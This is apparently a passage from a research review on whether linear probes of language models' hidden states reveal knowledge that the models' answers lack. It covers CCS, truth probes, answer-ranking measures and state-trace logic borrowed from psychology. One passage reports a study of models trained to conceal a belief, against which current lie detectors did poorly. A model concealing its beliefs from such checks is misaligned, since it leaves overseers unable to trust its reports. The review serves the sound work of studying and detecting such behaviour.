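The idea was that knowledge should be consistent in this way, but that few other features of a model's hidden states would be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. If *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms are 0. The feature could be whether the correct answer is yes, but it could also be whether the question mentions an animal.

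The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Without these words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

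Levinstein and Herrmann found problems with probes trained on labelled data too. Their probes on LLaMA 30B were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements, a subject absent from the training data, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even when the training data included the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies, the probes were only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated scientific statements. Their CCS probes were 50% to 57% accurate and often just detected whether a sentence contained a negation.

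They also argue that better data could not completely solve the problem, because researchers can label only statements they know to be true or false. Among such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", so a probe could be detecting any of these.

Bao and colleagues reply that the failure on negation came from the language models, not the probes, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard for showing that a model represents truth.

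Research on unsupervised probes has mostly confirmed the concern about prominent features. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced the problem to the second term of the CCS formula, which favours directions along which the hidden states vary most. They replaced the formula with one that gives the same solution every time, and found that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a related limit. Its method, which searches for labels that are consistent according to the model, did no better than chance at discovering an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

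In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including prompting and probes trained on an easier task. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt included a question about accuracy. No method performed reliably across all the tests.

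A more direct test of claim 3 needs models whose beliefs researchers already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to conceal a belief that was visible in their written reasoning. Probes that could detect lies induced by a prompt did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been chosen for having beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

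### What a well-controlled probe establishes

Some probes pass most of these controls. In the logic experiment, the probe had an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. The probe's AUC was no higher than 0.60 in the first few layers and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. An obvious clue in the wording would probably have been available much earlier.

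In logic and arithmetic, the text already determines the right answer, so finding information about it in the hidden states is unsurprising. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so its success shows that little computation is still needed to extract the answer. If linear probes on the original text and on a randomised network have no similar success, the model's layers must have done most of the computation needed to get from the text to the answer.

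Nothing in the wording of a factual statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" shows that it is true. If a probe correctly classifies statements about cities absent from its training data as true or false, and the wording contains no clue to their truth, the knowledge must have come from the model's weights.

Success on a very different task is even stronger evidence, because the probe can't have learned that task from its training labels. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe's AUC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or".

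Results like these can support premise 4. They show that the model computed or retrieved information related to the answer, by which layer that information was available, and at least how much of it there is. They don't show that the model uses the information, because training can leave a model with representations that help with some tasks but play no part in the one under study.

The direction a probe finds may differ from the one the model uses. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true statements from false ones from the direction in which moving a hidden state would make the model treat a true statement as false. The two can differ when truth is correlated with another feature, because the best separating direction also corrects for that feature. Testing whether a model uses a representation therefore requires changing its hidden states and checking whether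 its answers change.

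## What studies of hidden knowledge measured

Studies that report hidden knowledge in language models have compared probes against different kinds of model output. Some used one-word answers, some used the probabilities of whole answers, and some asked the model to judge an answer it was shown. The studies also used different scales, and their results can support different premises.

### The first reports

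In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) compared the answers of six models with those of CCS, a probe trained without labels, on ten datasets of two-choice questions. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. The other five models' answers were 62.8% correct on average, and the probe's were 71.2%.

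Part of this gap came from the decision threshold. Burns and colleagues moved each model's threshold until it gave the two answers equally often, and average accuracy rose to 67.2%. Most of the probe's remaining four-point lead came from one model, T5, on which it led by 12.7 points. It led by an average of 1.9 points on the other four models, though it trailed by 2.2 points on RoBERTa. A paired t-test across the five models gives a p-value of about 0.18, so these averages don't show that the probe would beat threshold-adjusted answers in models generally.

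The scoring also favoured the probe slightly. CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes", and Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate. On 400 test questions, a probe guessing at random would average about 52%.

In another experiment, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions affected the models in a similar way, so the drop may be due to the unfamiliar format rather than to the model giving answers it knew were wrong.

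The result also depended on which part of the model the probe read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The probe on the encoder kept its accuracy, but the accuracy of a probe on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the accuracy of the answers did. The information may have been partly lost between the encoder and the decoder, which could happen in a single process.

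In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network called SAPLMA to label statements true or false from the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising a topic. But SAPLMA has three hidden layers, so it can do more of the computation itself than a linear probe can. Its correct labels also don't show that the models lie, because the models never asserted the prepared statements.

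### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues asked whether the gap between probes and answers resembled lying. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and factual assertions (CREAK). The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

| Dataset | Model | Answers | Probe | Combined |
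|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for these gaps, and the BoolQ gaps are too small to interpret without them. The correct answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is yes, so the models and probes may have done little more than answer yes. That would also explain why both models scored exactly 61.8%.

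Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the two do well on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, though they use the word without claiming that the models intended to deceive. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

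Their main explanation for the probes' lead is better calibration. But calibration affects accuracy only if it moves a probability across 50%. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 95% for a group of statements of which 70% are true. Calibration would lower that probability to 70%, and the model would still answer "true". If only 40% of the statements were true, calibration would lower it to 40%, and the answer would change to "false".

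Burns and colleagues' results for GPT-J suggest that a misplaced threshold explains only a little of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. Across ten datasets, rebalancing GPT-J's answers raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 56.0%, while a probe trained on labels reached 78.1%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the probe's training on labels. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL answered more accurately than a probe on the original model on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ.

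### One pathway or two

Liu and colleagues conclude that most mismatches reflect "different prediction pathways". The best evidence for this is the last column of the table. For GPT-J on SciQ, combining the probe with the output was 1.9 points more accurate than using the probe alone. If the output were only a degraded copy of what the probe reads, adding it would not have helped.

However, a single pathway could produce the same numbers. Suppose GPT-J computes one verdict on each SciQ question, which is right 95% of the time, and the output and the probe each reflect this verdict with their own random error. With normally distributed errors of suitable sizes, the output would be right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the best weighted combination 90.5%, exactly as observed. The combination is more accurate because the errors partly cancel. The output's errors might come from a preference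 for common words, and the probe's from its limited training data.

The two methods also had different inputs. The probe used the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer, while the output score used the state after the question alone. Recognising a right answer can be easier than producing it, so this difference may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format per experiment, and they expect better prompts to substantially change the mix of disagreements, especially on CREAK.

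### Detecting a model's errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions in free text and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Orgad and colleagues compared the probes with six scores from the model's output. Some summarised the logits of the generated tokens, and others used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was right.

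The table gives AUCs for the instruction-tuned versions of two models. The third column is for a probe on the last token of the question, before the model writes anything.

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
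| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

This comparison measures both sides on the same scale. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the probe's lead converts to an increase in accuracy from about 68% to 77% under the conversion formula.

But a probe that uses only the question beats the best output score in four of the six cases, even though it can predict only whether the model is likely to succeed. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predict this about as well as the model's own. Models tend to make more mistakes on Winobias sentences that go against gender stereotypes, so a probe could predict many errors just by detecting those sentences.

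Probes were also better at detecting some kinds of error than others. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to predict the pattern of those answers. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. The probes may therefore detect uncertainty better than falsehood. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study with a similar result, in which a model's internal states after retrieving a wrong fact were indistinguishable from its states when it was right.

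Orgad and colleagues next used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. All 30 respond to the same question, so recognising easy questions doesn't help the probe here. When they asked Mistral which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose "Blaenavon", the correct answer.

For this version of Mistral, the probe's choices on TriviaQA were 71% correct, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer. For the base version, without instruction tuning, the probe scored 62% and the most frequent answer 65%. The probe did better on mathematics, where it beat the most frequent answer by 8 to 13 percentage points in three of the four models and tied with it in the fourth.

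Orgad and colleagues emphasise questions that a model usually answers with the same wrong answer but occasionally gets right. On these TriviaQA questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral's most frequent answer was right 0% of the time, because of how they selected the questions, and the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time. On questions the model usually got right, its most frequent answer was right 99% of the time and the probe's choice 89%.

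Probes trained on one dataset rarely beat the best logit score when tested on another. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have "many 'skill-specific' truthfulness mechanisms". But a probe may also fail on a new dataset because it learned patterns specific to the old one, so the failure can't show how many mechanisms a model has.

### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. They start with a question, a set of plausible answers and a method of scoring them. They form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and measure knowledge as

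*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

*K* is close to an AUC calculated for each question and then averaged over questions. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a higher average *K* than every external score (one that uses only the model's token probabilities). A probe can't raise its *K* by recognising easy questions, and the same is true of Orgad and colleagues' choice among 30 answers. As with any AUC, a misplaced threshold doesn't affect the result.

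The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model gave a greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. For 64% of questions, none of these was the answer in the dataset, so Gekhman and colleagues added it. Another language model graded the answers, and humans who checked its grades found that more than 99% were accurate.

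The researchers compared four scores. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and recorded the probability it gave to the label "correct" rather than "incorrect". The fourth came from a linear probe, trained on 2,000 other questions and applied to the model's hidden state after the question and answer.

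The probe had the highest average *K* for all three models on all four types of question. Gekhman and colleagues tested each of these 12 differences by splitting the questions into 50 groups of about nine and running a paired t-test between the probe and the best external score. All 12 differences were significant. Because the tests compare the two scores directly, this result establishes premise 1 for these models and questions.

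The average relative gap was 40%, but relative gaps are hard to interpret. A rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7 is a 40% gain, and so is a rise from 0.7 to 0.98. If *K* is treated as an AUC, the first rise adds about 0.7 to *d*′ and the second adds about 2.2.

The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues infer that models differ in how fully they express their knowledge. They tested the gap within each model, but showing that Gemma's gap is larger than Llama's would require an interaction test.

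### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate their measure with Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
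| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so *K* is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie counts as a failure in *K*.

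The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". It also gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so a researcher who used it as a yes-or-no classifier would judge all six answers wrong.

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but when shown the answer, it gave "correct" a probability of 98%, a score called P(True). Part of the gap between knowing and saying can therefore be detected without a probe, because the model can recognise an answer it fails to produce. P(True) was the best of the three external scores in all 12 comparisons.

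### Could a better output score close the gap?

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They trained the probe on labelled answers and chose its best layer, but did not train the external scores.

The simplest is calibration. Rescaling a score or moving its threshold can't change *K*, because neither affects the order of the answers, but a correction that differs from answer to answer could. For example, "BMW" is a common word, so a model may give it a high probability after many questions about vehicles. Researchers could divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral question, much as Zhao and colleagues used "N/A" to estimate label bias, and this might move "Volvo Buses" up the ranking.

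Researchers could also improve the output-based score by training it. They could combine P(True) from several wordings with the other probabilities, fitting the weights to the same 2,000 questions. This score would still use only the model's output, so if it matched the probe, the probe's advantage would have come from its training. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that training could matter a lot, and in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the untrained logit margin's for the 8B model.

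Early experiments by Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the gap would remain. They trained a probe on the prompt that asks the model to judge a proposed answer, and it did about as well as their main probe. So the hidden states contained the information at the point where the model had to give its judgment, but P(True) did not fully reflect it. This resembles what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment, although the probe could use the best layer and P(True) depends on the last one.

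Premise 4 is also not secure. The training and test questions were about different facts, so the probe could not have learned the test answers from its training labels. Gekhman and colleagues also used wrong answers that the model itself had generated. This avoided a weakness of earlier studies, including Azaria and Mitchell's, which used invented false answers that a probe could reject just because the model gave them low probability.

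But the right answers in the training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes odd phrasing more common. The probe could have partly learned to recognise the dataset's style. A classifier that reads only the text, or a probe on another model's hidden states, would help test whether it did.

### Answers that the models never gave

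Gekhman and colleagues found that all the sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

These cases make up about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong. A random ranking would match this rate only if there were about five wrong candidates per question, and 1,000 samples will often produce more. So the result is probably not luck, although a preference for the dataset's wording could contribute, because the correct answers came from the dataset.

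The gains in answer accuracy were smaller than the relative gaps suggest. On average, 21.2% of the models' greedy answers were correct. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. This comparison did not include P(True), the strongest external score. When Gekhman and colleagues added the dataset's answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

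Gemma had the largest gap in *K*, but the probe improved Gemma's accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.3 points for Llama. The two measures can differ because *K* counts every pair of answers, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

### Reports from 2026

*Structured but Silent* extends the claim from facts to task planning. Its three labels record whether the information a user's request needs is available or has to come from an outside source, whether that information needs processing, and whether carrying out the request would change something in the world. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs an outside source but no processing, and answering it changes nothing.

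The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. The table compares how often the probes got all three labels right with how often the models did when prompted with four worked examples.

| Model | Probe | Model's stated labels | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 (23.4 to 28.6) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 (29.8 to 35.8) |
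| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 25.3 (22.4 to 28.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.3% | 38.2 (35.0 to 41.3) |

The intervals account for requests that share a scenario, so the gaps are well established. For Llama, the probe was right and the model wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. McNemar's test would give a *z* of nearly 14.

Requiring all three labels to be right makes the gap look larger than it is on any one label. Llama trailed its probe by 18.5 points on the source of the information, 8.5 points on processing and 1.2 points on changes to the world. The source label depends on the convention that "available" includes anything the model should already know, so the probe's extra training examples may have helped most there.

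The paper acknowledges that other prompts or training might lead the models to state the labels correctly. It compares the probe with the labels the models state, not with the probabilities the models assign to them, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the gap. It doesn't test whether the models use the information the probe detects when they choose a tool.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the OLMo 2 family of models, whose public training data let them check which facts a model had seen. They report that models encode rare facts with "high separability (84%)" but express them only 54% of the time. The 54% is the 7B model's accuracy on four-choice questions about things mentioned only once in its training data. The 84% is the average probability a probe gave to the correct answers. A probe that gave 84% to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same score.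 Ye and colleagues say the two measures are not directly comparable, and they rely on rankings across conditions instead.

Their study also makes a closer comparison, in which Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (SAPLMA) chose the right option on 75.7% of the same questions, compared with 53.6% for the model. The gap was 22 points for the 7B model and 11 points for the 32B model. Some of the gap may come from randomness, since the model's accuracy is an average over its greedy answer and ten random samples, while the classifier always picks the highest-scoring option.

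Questions about recent news raise more doubt. Ye and colleagues collected questions about events after March 25, 2025, the release cut-off for OLMo 2, and removed any that the models could answer without options. SAPLMA chose the right option 52.9% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the 7B model. This 20-point lead is nearly as large as its lead on the rare facts, although the model should have had no hidden knowledge of the events, so the classifier probably used clues in the options. On RealTime QA, a second set of recent questions, SAPLMA had almost no lead (34.6% against 33.9%).

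The table compares the studies with the first four premises, and includes Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment on their smallest model.

| Study | 1. The results differ | 2. They differ on one scale | 3. The output lacks the information | 4. The model computed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Unclear across models | Yes, accuracy with rebalanced thresholds | Partly tested | Doubtful, as CCS can find other features |
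| Liu and colleagues | Clear on CREAK, no tests reported | Accuracy, with the model's threshold uncorrected | Not tested | Uncertain, as training may explain the lead |
| Orgad and colleagues | Yes, in most comparisons | Yes, AUC | Partly, against untrained scores | Weak when the AUC mixes questions |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Yes, 12 paired tests | Yes, *K* | Partly, against three untrained scores | Partly, without a text-only comparison |
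| *Structured but Silent* | Yes | Accuracy, with unequal training | Not tested | Partly, as probes beat text-only classifiers |
| Ye and colleagues | Likely on rare facts, no test reported | Only for SAPLMA | Not tested | Doubtful, given the lead on unseen events |
| Villuri and colleagues | Yes | Yes, AUC | Only a small part | Largely, after controls for wording |

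## When a real difference calls for two mechanisms

In Gekhman and colleagues' study, probes ranked answers better than every output score tested. Even if further checks confirmed that the model had computed the information the probes used and that its output lacked it, they would not show whether such a difference requires two mechanisms (premise 5).

### What one lossy process predicts

A language model computes its output from its hidden states. Under forced choice, the last steps form a chain:

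final hidden state → logit margin → YES or NO

Each step uses only the result of the step before. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to any such chain:

information in the answer ≤ information in the margin ≤ information in the hidden state

"Information" here means information about the right answer. Anyone who has the hidden state can calculate the margin from it and apply the best rule for the margin, so the best possible classifier on the hidden state never does worse than the best classifier on the margin. It does better unless the margin preserves everything in the hidden state that helps identify the right answer.

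A hidden state might contain only two numbers, both reflecting a single verdict, each with its own random error and a *d*′ of 1. If the model's output vector uses only the first number, the margin also has a *d*′ of 1, and at most 69% of the answers can be correct. A probe that adds the two numbers has a *d*′ of √2 ≈ 1.41, because the errors partly cancel, and it can be correct 76% of the time. The probe leads by seven points, although the model has only one verdict and one route to the output.

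Both the one-mechanism and two-mechanism hypotheses predict that a good probe will do at least as well as the model's output, so this result favours neither. The size of the gap between them shows how much information the model loses between the probed layer and the output, but not how many mechanisms it has.

In priming experiments, by contrast, the brain does not calculate a person's answer from their reaction time, or vice versa, so nothing guarantees that the indirect measure will carry more information. An advantage for the indirect measure, like the one Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found, is therefore more informative than a probe's advantage over a model's output.

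The inequality applies strictly to the final hidden state, or to all the hidden states in a layer together. A probe on one token's state in a middle layer may miss information at other tokens that later layers still use. A real probe may also be much less accurate than the best possible classifier. An output can therefore do better than a probe, but neither limitation makes it harder for one mechanism to explain cases where the probe does better than the output.

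### Schmidt and Vorberg's model

Psychologists have worked out which results a single source of information cannot produce. Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, describes a model that he developed with Dirk Vorberg. It contains a direct measure *D*, such as people's answers about a prime, and an indirect measure *I*, such as the prime's effect on reaction times. Each may depend on conscious information *c* and unconscious information *u*:

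*D* = *D*(*c*, *u*) and *I* = *I*(*c*, *u*)

The model's starting assumption is only weak monotonicity, meaning that if either kind of information increases, neither measure decreases on average. The null hypothesis is that *u* has no influence, so *c* alone drives both measures. Three patterns of results can count against this hypothesis, but each needs a different assumption.

| Pattern | Result | Assumption needed to infer a second source |
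|---|---|---|
| Simple dissociation | *D* is at chance and *I* is above chance | *D* responds to any amount of *c*, however small |
| Sensitivity dissociation | *I* is more sensitive than *D* | *D* is at least as sensitive to *c* as *I* is |
| Double dissociation | A change of conditions moves *D* and *I* in opposite directions | Neither measure decreases when *c* increases |

A simple dissociation is what neuropsychology calls a single dissociation. It requires the demanding assumption that *D* is above chance whenever *c* is above zero. Schmidt compares a measure that fails this requirement to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the case. Random error in the direct measure is enough to violate the assumption. Researchers could instead assume that *I* responds only to *u*, but they would need evidence for that too.

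A sensitivity dissociation occurs when an indirect task shows greater sensitivity than a direct task on the same scale. Stein and Sterzer (2014), in *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*, point out that its assumption fails if the indirect task is simply more sensitive to the same conscious information.

A double dissociation requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose *c* alone drives both measures. If *c* increases between two conditions, neither measure can fall; if it decreases, neither can rise; and if it stays the same, neither can change. So *c* alone cannot make one measure rise while the other falls. The argument holds however *u* affects either measure, and *D* need not be at chance. Schmidt concludes that researchers can demonstrate unconscious processing with stimuli that people consciously see.

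This reasoning requires both measures to test the same distinction. In the direct tasks of Dehaene and colleagues' experiment, participants had to detect the prime and tell it apart from random letters, not judge whether it was smaller or larger than 5. Goel and colleagues' comparison of planted errors with wrong final answers has a similar mismatch.

Even a clear double dissociation does not show what the two sources are. Stein and Sterzer note that researchers must choose labels such as "conscious" and "unconscious" beforehand.

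### Priming that rises while visibility falls

Schmidt's main example is a 2003 study by Vorberg and colleagues. Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed. A briefer arrow, the prime, appeared first, and the arrow they responded to also masked the prime. The priming effect grew as the delay between the arrows increased.

With a 17-millisecond prime and a 140-millisecond mask, participants identified the prime's direction no better than chance, even over more than 3,000 trials each. That was a simple dissociation. In a second experiment, Vorberg and colleagues varied the durations of the prime and the mask. With one combination, identification of the prime got markedly worse as the delay increased, then improved again, while priming increased throughout. While identification was getting worse, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which a single source could not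 cause under the model's assumption.

*Induced dissociations* (Biafora and Schmidt, 2019) calls simple dissociations "tired warhorses" and double dissociations "unicorns", precious but rare, and describes a way to create double dissociations. A longer delay increases priming, and a mask with higher contrast makes the prime harder to identify. Biafora and Schmidt therefore raised the contrast along with the delay, so that priming could increase while identification became worse. They obtained this result with both shapes and colours. The method works only if the mask's contrast has little effect on priming.

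### Applying the test to a probe and an output

If the probe takes the place of *I* and the output takes the place of *D*, then *c* is the information that affects both, and *u* is the information that affects only the probe. This second source, *u*, need not be a second mechanism. In the two-number example, *u* could be the second number's random error, which the output vector ignores.

The way the probe is trained can also distort comparisons between prompts. If a researcher trains a new probe for each prompt, its accuracy could change because the training data changed. A probe trained on one prompt and reused on the others may get worse even if the information is still there, because new wording can shift the hidden states away from those it was trained on. A reasonable compromise is to train one probe on all the prompts together, fix its weights and compare its AUC with the margin's on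 new questions.

When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in UnifiedQA's prompt, the model's answers became less accurate and the probe became slightly more accurate. These results look like a double dissociation, but if the probe's small rise was due to chance, the two accuracies did not really move in opposite directions.

Even if the rise was real, a single chain of steps could explain it without two parallel routes. The encoder might have held slightly more information while the decoder lost much more of it, which would fit the drop in the decoder probe's accuracy. A chain can produce a double dissociation when a change of prompt affects both the amount of information early in the chain and the amount lost later. The result would show that at least two quantities had changed, but they could belong to successive steps.

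### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends the reasoning behind double dissociations to many conditions at once. *Dimensions in data* (Newell and Dunn, 2008) recommended its wider use in psychology. Each condition becomes one point on a graph, with one measure on each axis. If a single hidden quantity drives both measures, and neither measure falls as that quantity rises, all the points lie on one rising curve, which can have any shape.

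Suppose a probe and a model's forced-choice answers have the following accuracies with five prompts. The probe's results are the same in both cases.

| Prompt | Probe | Output, case 1 | Output, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 68% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 62% | 74% |
| 4 | 83% | 73% | 66% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 86% |

In case 1, the probe scores 4 to 13 points higher than the output, but one source can explain both because the output's *d*′ is always a third of the square of the probe's *d*′. In case 2, the probe gains 8 points between prompts 3 and 4 while the output loses 8, so no rising curve relating the two scores can pass through both points.

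Both changes have to be real, so the study needs enough data to detect each. Both would be significant with 500 separate questions for each prompt, but neither would be with 100.

The output in case 2 could also have a misplaced threshold. If its margins with prompt 4 allowed 80% accuracy at the best threshold, a threshold 1.25 standard deviations away would give 66%. With the best threshold for every prompt, the output's accuracies might be 52%, 56%, 74%, 80% and 86%, which fit a single curve. Dunn, Kalish and Newell acknowledge in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (2014) that accuracy does not rise steadily with response bias, because too much bias in either direction lowers it. Plotting AUCs instead of accuracies avoids this problem. Villuri and colleagues found that prompts changed accuracy much more than AUC, so the choice of measure could easily affect the result.

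### What one curve or several can mean

Dunn and colleagues give two explanations for each result. If the points lie on one curve, there may be one hidden quantity, or several that the chosen conditions did not separate. For example, if a study varies only model size, and larger models are better at everything, almost any two measures will lie on one curve. Varying something else as well addresses this problem.

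If the points do not lie on one curve, there may be more than one hidden quantity, or one of the measures may sometimes fall when the quantity behind it rises. Neither explanation requires separate mechanisms. *State-trace analysis*, a paper on a connectionist network, reports simulations in which changing a simple recurrent network's learning rate produced several curves. The learning rate was a second varying quantity, but the network had no second system.

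The choice of participants can also matter. Zeithamova and Maddox reported in 2006 that remembering something else at the same time made it harder to learn categories defined by a simple rule, but hardly affected the learning of other categories. They inferred two learning systems. When Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010) reanalysed the data, the results did not fit one curve at first, but did when they excluded people who had not learned the categories. Three modified replications also gave evidence of a single resource.

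A language-model study can have the same problem if it includes models that cannot do the task and so answer at chance in every condition. If one group has more of these models than another, the group averages can move off a common curve even though every model that can do the task stays on it.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction test can show that a new prompt helps a probe more than it helps an output. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers can infer little about the underlying processes from such a result unless they know how the measure relates to those processes. The figures below, from the conversion formulas, show why.

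| Scale | Output before and after | Output's gain | Probe before and after | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% to 69% | 9 points | 84% to 93% | 9 points |
| *d*′ | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.06 |

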